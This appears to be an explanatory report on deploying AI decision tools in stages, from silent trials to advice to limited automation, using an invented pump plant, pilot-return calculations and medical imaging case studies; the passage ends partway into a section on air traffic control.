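# Staged Deployment of AI Decision Tools and the Role of Explanations in User Trust

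## What staged deployment means

Staged deployment means introducing a new tool into an organisation in steps, each giving the tool more to do than the last. Companies, hospitals and power-grid operators use it for *decision tools*, software that recommends decisions a person would otherwise make unaided. These organisations often call the steps "crawl, walk, run". In this report, the *operator* is the person who receives the recommendation, who knows the work well but is not a data specialist.

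A hypothetical plant relies on many pumps, but its maintenance crew can open only some of them each week. Maintenance planners choose which ones based on the service calendar, complaints from the control room and what they remember of each machine. The plant then buys a tool that uses vibration and temperature sensors and old repair records to recommend which pumps to inspect each week. The tool shows a short reason beside each recommendation, such as a bearing that has been vibrating more strongly for some time.

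The first stage, crawl, is here a *silent trial* (also called shadow mode), in which the tool works on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. The tool runs on one group of pumps, and a data team stores its weekly list. The planners go on choosing inspections as they always have, so a wrong recommendation doesn't affect their choices. Later the team compares the stored lists with what the crew found inside the pumps and with the breakdowns that followed.

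Next, in the walk stage, planners see the list on their screens, with the reason for each recommendation. They still make the decisions, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an *override*. The tool can now cause harm, but only through a planner's decision, for instance when a planner drops a worrying pump from the week's plan because the tool ranked it low.

In the run stage, the tool becomes routine in one of two ways. Every planner may use it for every pump while still deciding each case, or the tool may book some inspections by itself within limits. For example, it may be allowed to order a vibration check but not to shut a pump down. Before each move that gives the tool more scope or authority, it must meet a condition that the organisation has set in advance, called a *stage gate*.

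The industrial software company IFS uses "crawl", "walk" and "run" differently. Its scheme for manufacturers, described in TechFinitive's *The Crawl, Walk, Run framework for industrial AI*, grades both the quality of the model and how far the manufacturer has built it into its work. Crawling means building the simplest model that does slightly better than existing methods on historical data. Walking means adding data sources, such as pressure or electrical current, and making predictions alongside the old process. Running means using the predictions in routine planning, though engineers can still overrule them.

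In *A Practical Path to AI Adoption* (2026), staffing-company executive Chris Loope instead defines the stages by risk. The crawl stage covers chores like drafting job descriptions, the walk stage covers tools that match or rank candidates, and the run stage covers tools that inform consequential decisions about them. Oversight increases with each stage, from a basic usage policy to audit trails and legal review. A tool does not have to move through the stages in turn, so a ranking tool starts at the walk stage.

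From here on, this report uses "crawl," "walk" and "run" as they were used at the pump plant. Crawl is a narrow or silent pilot, walk is visible advice with a person deciding, and run is routine wide use or automatic action within limits. A test on historical data alone comes before crawl in this report, though IFS counts it as crawling.

### Cases, authority and trust

A rollout can grow in three ways. The tool can cover more pumps or sites, it can gain authority by moving from hidden output to advice to action, and the planners can come to trust it more. These tend to increase together, so it is easy to treat growth in one as a reason for growth in another.

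Suppose the tool has advised on every pump for a long time and little has gone wrong. That record reflects the planners' judgment as well as the tool's advice, so it doesn't by itself justify letting the tool book inspections. The planners rejected its odd suggestions, perhaps without recording that they did, and nobody will reject them once the tool books inspections on its own. Similarly, if the tool safely books checks on cooling-water pumps that each have a standby, that doesn't justify letting it book checks on pumps that carry acid. The planners' trust isn't evidence that the tool works well either. They may like it because it usually agrees with them or because its list saves them tedious work, and neither reason bears on whether it can spot a failing seal.

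Users can give an AI tool more authority as they come to trust it, without anyone formally deciding that they should. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a February 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic of people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving its steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Their experience may have given them good reason to, but the figures don't show whether the agent's work justified that freedom.

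A person can also lose authority in practice while formally keeping it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an "approver", a user the agent consults only about failures, risky steps or actions that need consent. The paper lists preventing those approvals from becoming meaningless as an open question. A planner with a very long list to approve would face the same problem.

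Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction between ability and authority into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate an AI system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company permits. The ability rating limits how much the company can permit. Within that limit, reviewers choose a permitted level by asking how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can reverse it and who answers for it. Their table puts predictive maintenance at the second level of ability and allows it, at most, to give advice. By that standard, a pump tool that only forecasts and advises would need further abilities before reviewers could consider letting it book visits.

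One of the two deployed systems that Zheng and colleagues describe is similar to the pump plant. It supports engineers in oil and gas fields who must review about 20,000 written field reports a year, and its tasks include reading pump performance charts. The system could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent answer and much of the physical work, such as putting equipment down a well, can't be undone. The other system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person still approves its consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems use. The company can raise or lower a system's permissions without reassessing its ability. Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of results at higher and lower permission levels,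 so their case for restraint rests on argument.

### Where the phrase and the levels come from

The phrase "crawl, walk, run" was used earlier in American military training. Under the U.S. Army's field manual on training, *FM 7-0* (2021), commanders arrange exercises from relatively simple to increasingly complex, so that each skill builds on an earlier one. The Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) describes the same method.

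Accounts of the origin differ. StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2003) credits officers of the 5th Infantry Division, who made units repeat each step until they could do it after realistic mock battles at the National Training Center in California showed how little troops had learned. The Marine Corps Association's *Warning to TECOM* traces the roots to the rapid mobilisations of the two world wars and dates the formal adoption to after Vietnam. The idea, at least, is older than the 1980s. *Military Training*, an Army manual from the Second World War era, ruled out training larger units until the smaller ones had reached the necessary stage. It is hard to establish whether business writers took the phrase from the Army or directly from the way babies learn to walk.

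In the military version, *FM 7-0* has leaders train to a standard rather than a timetable, and a unit that misses the standard repeats the task. This is effectively a stage gate, which matters for software too. But military training increases the difficulty of the exercise, while a software rollout also increases the tool's authority. A separate, older literature covers that increase in authority.

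Staged deployment has its origins in research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how that work changes with the degree of automation. They proposed a scale of ten levels. Near the bottom a person takes an active part in deciding, and at the top the computer has taken over and the person is no longer involved. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the levels that researchers now propose for agents back to this scale, through the levels of driving automation.

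A single ladder describes the pump tool poorly, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of them a little or a lot. During the silent trial, the pump tool already gathers and analyses sensor data without human help, but its selections have no effect. In the walk stage, its selections go to a planner. The tool carries out decisions itself only in the automatic form of the run stage.

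Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the level of automation for each function mainly by its effect on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and how harmful its consequences could be. They put human performance first because automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing some of it. For example, a planner who used to look for failing pumps now checks a list.

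Later researchers questioned how well such models predict behavior. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level of automation specifies who may do what, but how planners will treat the list is a matter of trust and reliance.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as a person's attitude that something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A planner trusts the tool in this sense if they expect it to find the pumps that are about to fail and will take the blame if one floods the basement. *Reliance* is a behaviour, such as sending the crew to the pump at the top of the tool's list.

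People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. As Lee and See point out, an operator may trust a system but have no time to use it. A planner with serious doubts about the list may still follow it because the supervisor wants a written reason for every override. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, cites recent evidence that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. A survey of the planners' trust therefore cannot replace a record of their decisions.

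Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the advice:

- *Over-reliance* is following the tool when it is wrong. A loose sensor leads the tool to rank a pump low. The planner has heard that pump grinding and leaves it off the plan all the same.
- *Under-reliance* is rejecting the tool when it is right. The tool flags a pump fresh from a rebuild, the planner strikes it out because rebuilt pumps don't fail, and the seal goes.
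- *Appropriate reliance* is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. The planner sends the crew to the rebuilt pump, as the tool recommends, and to the grinding one, which it ranked low.

Both kinds of failure predate modern AI. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

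Appropriate reliance requires users to distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. A planner who accepts every recommendation from a mostly accurate tool will mostly choose well, but Raees and Papangelis count this as mere compliance because the planner hasn't made that distinction. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for scoring the difference between compliance and appropriate reliance. Trust can also be more or less specific. A planner might have good reason to trust the tool on bearings, where vibration gives warning of a failure, but much less reason to trust it on seals.

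All of this assumes that someone can eventually establish which advice was correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the goal of matching trust to a tool's real merits originated in industrial settings and suits well-defined problems with checkable answers. They think researchers have applied it too broadly in fields such as medicine and finance, where the goals themselves may be unclear. The pump tool mostly avoids this problem because the crew can open a pump and look. But if a pump keeps running and nobody opens it, the crew can't be sure whether it has a fault.

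### The case for staging

The argument for going in stages rests on four premises.

1. People learn trust from experience. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that depends on history, and they cite a study of workers adapting to new technology whose trust began in trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how the technology worked and ended in something like faith. TechFinitive gives the practical version: engineers who see predictions match real events are far more likely to use them. On this premise a planner who has watched the tool through the walk stage will know how far to follow it in the run stage.

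2. Early errors are cheap. A pilot covers few pumps, its output stays hidden or passes through a planner, and a mistake in advice is one that, as Zheng and colleagues put it, a human reviewer can catch. The price also depends on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates approval, which designers can add or remove, from reversibility, which belongs to the action itself. A needless inspection costs the crew some hours, whereas a missed fault may cost the pump, whoever signed the plan.

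3. A good record on a small scale predicts a good record on a large one. Managers measure a pilot because they want to draw conclusions about the pumps outside it. For that to work, the rest of the plant has to resemble the pilot in its machines, in the state of its sensors and in the habits of its planners.

4. Explanations help people tell good advice from bad. An *explanation* is information that comes with a recommendation to show why the tool made it or how far the operator can rely on it; it may be a reason, a confidence score or something else. Loope tested vendors by asking what a recruiter could tell the candidate who came sixth on a list of five, and many had no answer. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation whose workings they can understand and which seems suited to the situation. The premise needs something stronger than that: the reason beside a pump must make the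 planner readier to follow the tool when it is right and readier to overrule it when it is wrong.

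## Choosing the first use and defining its return

Starting small is worthwhile only if the first stage produces useful evidence at low cost. Whether it does depends on which decision the organisation starts with and which measures it agrees on before anyone sees a recommendation.

### Tests for a first use

The first use should be a decision that people make often, because evidence builds up case by case. The invented pump plant decides 1,000 times a year whether to inspect a pump or leave it. A tool that advised on replacing the plant's main boiler might be just as good, but nobody could tell, because that decision comes up once in a few decades. The outcome also has to be known soon. The crew can see whether a bearing is worn when it opens a pump, but nobody can score a tool that picks apprentices until the apprentices have worked for some years.

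Errors should do little harm and be easy to reverse, because a pilot is partly meant to expose them. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) similarly advise small companies that want to use AI agents to start with processes that are frequent, digital, checkable and limited in the harm they can do. They advise against starting with hiring, pay, large automatic payments or safety-critical production control. Their paper synthesises existing studies and has no field data of its own, so these recommendations are based on reasoning.

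The data must be usable, but they don't have to be clean. TechFinitive warns that waiting for flawless data can keep a project in the planning stage. But the plant must be able to match each repair record to the right pump, and it can't if the crew logged repairs by building. Poor access to data can also produce wrong answers that look plausible. Denchev (2026), in *Why Most AI Pilots Never Reach Production*, describes an off-the-shelf assistant that returned 370 records in reply to a client's business question, when the correct number was 21,314. The assistant had used the wrong table and dropped a filter.

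Somebody in the business has to be responsible for the pilot, with the authority to change the planners' routine and the duty to end the project if it fails. The data team that builds the tool can't make planners write down why they removed a pump from the list.

Finally, the operators should want the problem solved, because they supply much of the evidence and have little reason to keep careful records for a tool that helps someone else. Planners who spend every Monday sorting complaints from the control room would welcome a ranked list of pumps to repair. The list wouldn't help if their main problem were a shortage of spare seals, because they still couldn't make the repairs.

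Organisations often choose AI uses for reasons other than return. IT-Online's *Businesses still battle to scale AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,303 people at large organisations by the research firm Gartner in early 2026, the most popular uses rarely brought the highest returns. In IT departments, the most common choices were detecting security threats and automating the help desk, but neither was among the three uses that most often brought positive returns.

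### Fixing the return in advance

Before the pilot starts, the plant should write down the baseline, the measure of success, the comparison group, the pilot's length and the result that would end it.

The baseline is how well the planners do alone, which in the invented example is 780 right decisions out of 1,000. To measure this, the plant must first define "right". An inspection might count as right if the crew finds a fault that needed repair, and leaving a pump alone might count as right if the pump then runs for a fixed period without breaking down.

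The measure is money saved, after the tool's cost. Each error avoided saves €2,000 on average and the tool costs €60,000 a year, so

net yearly return = €2,000 × (extra right decisions) − €60,000.

The tool breaks even if it helps the planners make 30 more right decisions, raising their total from 780 to 810. The total counts the planners' decisions because even a very accurate tool earns nothing if they ignore it whenever it disagrees with them.

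That sum treats all errors alike, which is rarely true in maintenance. Suppose that the planners' 220 errors are 44 missed failures costing €8,000 each and 176 needless inspections costing €500 each. The average is still €2,000, but the count of right decisions no longer shows whether a tool pays for itself:

| | Missed failures | Needless inspections | Right decisions | Net return at €2,000 per error | Net return at €8,000 and €500 |
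|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners alone | 44 | 176 | 780 | – | – |
| With tool A | 49 | 131 | 820 | +€20,000 | −€77,500 |
| With tool B | 29 | 216 | 755 | −€110,000 | +€40,000 |

Tool A improves accuracy but loses money, because the inspections it avoids cost less than the five additional pump failures it allows. Tool B saves money even though the planners make more errors with it. At these costs, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a failure exceeds €500 / (€500 + €8,000), or about 6 percent. If the two types of error cost the same, the threshold would be 50 percent. The plant should therefore agree on the cost of each type of error before the vendor sets the tool's cut-off.

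Tool B also needs 55 more visits a year, and the crew may not have time for them. If the number of visits is fixed, the tool can help only by sending the crew to a failing pump instead of a healthy one. Each swap corrects two errors and saves €8,500, so eight swaps, or 16 more correct decisions, would cover the cost.

The plant needs a comparison group because last year's 780 right decisions don't reliably show how many the planners would have made this year without the tool. A mild winter or a better batch of seals could add 30 by itself. The plant could choose half the pumps at random, show planners the advice for only those, and compare the two halves over the same weeks. The comparison would be imperfect because planners may apply what they learn from the tool to the other pumps.

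The smaller the gain the plant hopes to detect, the longer the pilot must run. With 500 decisions in each half, an estimate of the break-even gain, three percentage points, would have a margin of error of about five points either way. By the usual statistical standards, the plant would need about 5,700 decisions, nearly six years' worth, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain. Detecting a gain of eight points would take about nine months. The comparison is more precise if the plant records both the planner's choice and the tool's recommendation for each pump, as in a silent trial, because only the pumps on which they disagree then affect the result. However, this method compares the tool with the planners and can't show how well they would do together.

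It is easiest to agree on what result would end the project before anyone has spent a year on it. Gibson (2026), in *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*, reports on a Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers, of whom only 31 percent had rules for stopping a pilot. Organisations with such rules were 2.3 times as likely to be among the top performers. The rules may have helped, or well-run organisations may be more likely to write them. For the pump plant, a sensible rule would be to collect more data after a narrow miss and stop after a clear loss, because the estimate is noisy. If the true gain is exactly 30 decisions, the estimate will fall below 30 about half the time.

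### Why users' impressions are not enough

Planners may misjudge whether the tool helps, so relying on their opinion is risky, even though asking them would be much cheaper. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR's (2026) update on the work. Yet the developers believed that AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

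METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR regards these figures as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR thinks the missing tasks probably make the estimates understate the benefit, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

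So the first trial is poor evidence about today's coding tools, but it is still good evidence that people can sincerely believe in a gain that isn't there. Given the second trial, the pump plant should collect its baseline before the planners come to depend on the list, because after that they may refuse to work without it.

Users of AI tools still report large gains. When METR (2026) surveyed them that spring, their median estimates were that the tools made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

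A similar gap appears in companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, while 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. Both answers could be accurate, because when a planner finishes the weekly plan an hour early, the plant gains money only if someone uses that hour for work worth paying for.

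### Why pilots stall

The best-known figure on failed pilots isn't supported by the data in the report it comes from, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). The report, from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, announced that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Of the organisations it covered, 60 percent had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production. Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, observes that 80 percent had therefore never run such a pilot, and that about a quarter of those that did had succeeded.

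Even the one-quarter figure is uncertain. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report doesn't explain the sample sizes behind its percentages or how the samples relate to each other, so dividing one percentage by another may not be valid. Wiblin thinks the 5 percent comes from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. Fortune (2025), whose coverage made the claim famous, reported 150 interviews and 350 survey replies. Wiblin found 153 replies in the report itself, and Sanders, another critic, notes that NANDA collected them at four conferences.

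The definition of success was also demanding and vague. A pilot counted as a success only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and the report sets no threshold for "marked". According to Wiblin, the effect had to appear within six months, yet the report says large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full use, so some of their projects may have had no chance to qualify. The report's authors were also developing the kind of agent systems it recommends as the remedy. These problems make the 95 percent figure unusable as a failure rate, but they don't show that most pilots succeed.

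Surveys from 2026 have larger samples, but they measure different things. In Gartner's survey of information chiefs, as Gibson reports, about one AI use in five succeeded and 13 percent of respondents saw significant value across the enterprise. The other Gartner survey found that 22 percent of organisations had spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of their work, whereas Tinkoff and colleagues put the share scaling AI across the enterprise at 44 percent, up from 38 percent a year earlier. In a study by the consultancy BearingPoint, covered in BolNews' *AI Adoption Slows*, nearly three-quarters of companies reported positive financial results, but fewer than a third had moved beyond pilots. All these figures are self-reported, and a true failure rate would require following a fixed set of pilots from start to finish. Gartner's one in five is the closest figure here,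 but it covers every kind of AI use, so it is only a rough guide to the pump plant's chances of success.

Sources give different reasons for stalling. Respondents to NANDA's survey rated resistance to new tools as the most frequent barrier, followed by worries about output quality. BearingPoint's respondents most often named legal regulation (about 40 percent) and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems (34 percent). Denchev, who runs a company that builds such systems, blames pilots with no measurable goal, unready data, late governance, the lack of an owner, and users who give up on a tool after one confident wrong answer. The tests for a first use address several of these causes but would miss a legal obstacle. The plant should ask its lawyers and IT staff about the full rollout before it pays for the pilot.

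Organizations that measure the return on their AI projects seem to get better results, though the evidence is partly circular. Gartner's "high performers" reported positive returns on 81 percent of their AI projects, while low performers didn't know the return on 29 percent of theirs. But Gartner defines high performers partly by their habit of dropping weak projects, which itself raises the share of remaining projects with positive returns.

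### The easy-pilot objection

The tests for a first use select decisions that are frequent and easy to check, and where mistakes do little harm. The decisions an organisation most wants help with often have none of these features, so a successful pilot may be weak evidence of how the tool would perform on them.

The pump plant could lose money this way. Suppose the tool adds five right decisions per 100 for worn bearings, which give plenty of warning, and none for seals. If the plant piloted the tool only on bearings, it would expect 50 extra right decisions a year across the plant, worth €100,000. If half the plant's decisions are about seals, it would actually gain 25, worth €50,000, which doesn't cover the tool's cost.

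METR's data suggest that gains do vary this much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speedups from 5 to 25 percent depending on the tasks and developers, under assumptions chosen to favour high values. Estimates can also be too low. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes submitting neat, well-defined tasks and keeping back large, open-ended ones, where AI might have saved more time. Easy cases can understate a tool's value because people already handle them well.

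The best reply is that some decisions are hard to get right even though mistakes do little harm. The plant can run its pilot on pumps that have a standby but that planners still judge badly, including some with troublesome seals. It can report the results separately for each type of fault and set a new baseline for each later use instead of reusing the pilot's. A failure under these conditions is also informative. For example, if planners won't record their reasons on the cooling-water line, they are unlikely to do so where the work is more urgent.

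This answers the objection as far as the tool's accuracy goes, but it doesn't show how planners will treat the advice when a mistake could injure someone. A pilot in which errors have minor consequences never puts planners in that position, so a dangerous use needs its own trial, even if the first one went well.

### Government rules for pilots

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI and gives pilots special treatment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it, compare its expected benefit with the existing process, analyse its costs and have someone outside the project review the assessment.

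Pilots are exempt on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though the exemption gives no figure for either. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in or out where possible. The agency must still follow the ordinary practices where practicable. Agencies also list pilots in their inventories of AI uses under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

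The exemption makes it easier to try a tool, but it also relaxes the duty to compare the tool with existing practice when that comparison is easiest. An agency that doesn't measure a baseline during the pilot may find, as METR did, that it can't get a reliable one later.

The memorandum's deadline for existing high-impact uses passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies and found that some had complied, some had reclassified their uses and a few appeared to have missed the date. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's revised policy still cited the memorandum that autumn when defining high-impact AI. The department's chief AI officer can now waive the department's own requirements, but not government-wide policy.

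Whether a decision tool counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), and critics worried about that reading. Under the memorandum itself, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. If a hiring manager follows nearly every ranking a tool produces, the tool is the principal basis for hiring, even if the agency classed it as support.

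## Running the tool silently beside existing work

A tool that did well on old records can still fail on live ones, because live data may arrive late, in another format or from a different mix of cases. A silent trial exposes those failures before anyone acts on the tool's advice. It also records what the tool and the operator each chose independently in the same cases, which is impossible once operators see the advice.

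### The procedure

1. Freeze the version. The data team fixes the model, its cut-off and the steps that prepare the sensor data. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results describe two tools, perhaps with too few cases to judge either.
2. Connect live data. The tool gets its readings by the same route, and at the same time, as it would in real use. If the planners settle the week's inspections on Monday morning, a list that arrives on Monday afternoon counts as a failure.
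3. Hide the output from everyone who plans inspections.
4. Record the operator's own decision on every case the tool scores, before anyone knows the outcome. Leaving a pump alone is a decision too, though planners rarely write it down.
5. Establish what was right, using the definition agreed before the pilot. Whoever judges this shouldn't know what the tool recommended.
6. Compare the two sets of decisions case by case, because the totals don't show where they differ.
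7. Review the failures by type of fault, pump and sensor, and read some of the individual cases.

Hiding the output includes hiding it from people who both help run the trial and make the decisions. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), oversaw a model that reads kidney ultrasounds while she was treating children with the same condition. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she learned to anticipate the model's output during its silent trial. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80 to 58 percent. The hospital credits her exposure to the model, though one clinician's record can't rule out other causes. The change may have been good for her patients, but her unaided decisions were no longer independent of the model, so they would make a poor baseline.

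The right decision is hardest to establish for pumps that planners leave alone, because the plant learns only whether they break down within the set period. A slowly failing seal may outlast that period, and the tool's correct warning then counts as a mistake.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe a similar problem in cardiology. Researchers can check a model that detects heart disease from a cheap electrocardiogram only on patients who also had an echocardiogram, a costlier scan. The model's accuracy on those patients may not hold for other patients, who have a different rate of disease. The pump plant can reduce this problem by having the crew open a random sample of the pumps that planners left alone. The sample should include pumps the tool didn't flag, because otherwise planners could work out the tool's advice from the crew's schedule.

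### The four-way table

Suppose the silent trial at the invented plant covers a year's 1,000 decisions:

| | Planner right | Planner wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Tool wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

If the planners had always followed the tool, they would have made 850 right decisions instead of 780. At €2,000 per error avoided, the extra 70 are worth €140,000, or €80,000 after the tool's yearly cost. If they had followed it whenever it was right and overruled it whenever it was wrong, they would have made 950 right decisions, for a net return of €280,000. They would still have got the other 50 wrong, because the planner and the tool made the same wrong choice. If they had sided with the tool only when it was wrong, they would have made just 680 right decisions. The table therefore gives a range of 680 to 950 right decisions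 with the tool, depending on how the planners use its advice. The later section on measuring reliance uses these four totals.

With 270 disagreements, the margin of error on the tool's lead of 70 is

1.96 × √(170 + 100 − 70²/1,000) ≈ 32.

The low end of the estimate, 38 extra correct decisions, is above the break-even figure of 30. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the formula treats every decision as independent although the same pump comes up many times. The plant also needs separate tables for missed failures and needless inspections if their costs differ.

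The 100 cases in which only the planner was right are the most useful to read. Some may come from a loose sensor, which the plant can fix. In others, the planner may have heard a grinding noise that no sensor picks up. Planners need to know about such gaps before they see the tool's advice.

### A kidney model that failed on live data

The model that Rickard oversaw is an example of how much a silent trial can reveal. It is for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Doctors follow these infants for years with ultrasounds and sometimes painful tests. Most recover without treatment, but some need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery.

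The researchers measured the model's performance partly by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which the team had kept out of training. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on 523 kidney scans from new patients without showing the clinicians its predictions, and it scored 0.50.

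At the team's chosen cut-off, the model classed every kidney as obstructed. Its *sensitivity* (the share of obstructed kidneys it caught) was therefore 100 percent, but its *specificity* (the share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly identified) was zero. Reporting only sensitivity would have made the model appear flawless.

The researchers looked for differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNGs, while the original ones were JPEGs. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps didn't help until the team also saved them as JPEGs and loaded them again, which raised the score to 0.85.

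The original test could not have caught this, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. Joshi and colleagues argue that comparing the old and new data before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. They are probably right about the file format, which someone could have checked in minutes, but a team can only check for differences it has thought of.

The score of 0.85 came from scans the researchers had used to find the fault, so they needed new cases to confirm the repair. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where it scored 0.91. It caught 97 percent of obstructed kidneys and cleared 54 percent of the others. Since few of the kidneys were obstructed, those rates imply that about four in five of its flags were still false alarms.

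Kwong and colleagues also checked the results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity stayed above 90 percent in every group where they could measure it, but one postal area had no obstructed kidneys, so the trial couldn't show whether the model would detect one there. The trial counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. Surgeons' judgment and families' preferences affect the decision to operate, so a model could score well by reproducing surgeons' habits, even when those habits lead to poor decisions.

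A later study, *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (2024), tested the approach at several hospitals. Cincinnati Children's reports in *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* that sensitivity was at least 90 percent and specificity above 70 percent, even on independent data from other hospitals.

### Choosing settings for a chest X-ray tool

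A silent trial can also help an organisation choose a tool's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at seven hospital trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray, but "cancer" is not one of them, so each site must decide which findings should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist to read.

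Only about 1 percent of the chest X-rays that family doctors (GPs) request show a detectable lung cancer, so waiting for enough cancers to appear would have taken a long time. The team instead ran the software on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer to see how many it would have prioritised. It also ran the software silently on 13,802 X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024 to see how long the priority queue would be. The team compared three settings:

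| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers prioritised | GP X-rays prioritised | Priority X-rays per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with a strong link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |
| All 41 that might need priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |

Compared with the shortest list, the clinicians' list caught 65 more of the 1,282 cancers and doubled the priority queue. The longest list caught another 18 but lengthened the queue by a further three-quarters. The clinicians also had reason not to rely on the statistics alone, because some spinal conditions appeared linked to cancer. The team attributed this link to age, since the cancer patients averaged 71 years and the GP patients about 60.

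The last column is less certain than the others, because nobody checked which of the GP patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1 percent did. If the true figure were 0.5 percent, the clinicians' list would prioritise about 45 X-rays per cancer, and if it were 2 percent, about 11. They also report that 99.95 percent of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of detectable cancer, but a tool that prioritised nothing would reach 99 percent.

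The trial can't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The team included a cancer patient only if the original radiologist's report had noted an abnormality, so the sample had no cases in which only the tool was right. This selection is reasonable for software that reorders a queue, but a hospital that wanted a second reader would need a different trial. The team also chose the clinicians' list using the same data it used to measure performance, so the results need checking elsewhere.

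### When each decision changes the next case

In air traffic control, a direct comparison of the tool's decisions with the controller's soon stops being valid. If the tool would have turned an aircraft left and the controller didn't, the controller's next decision concerns traffic that would have been positioned differently if the controller had followed the tool.

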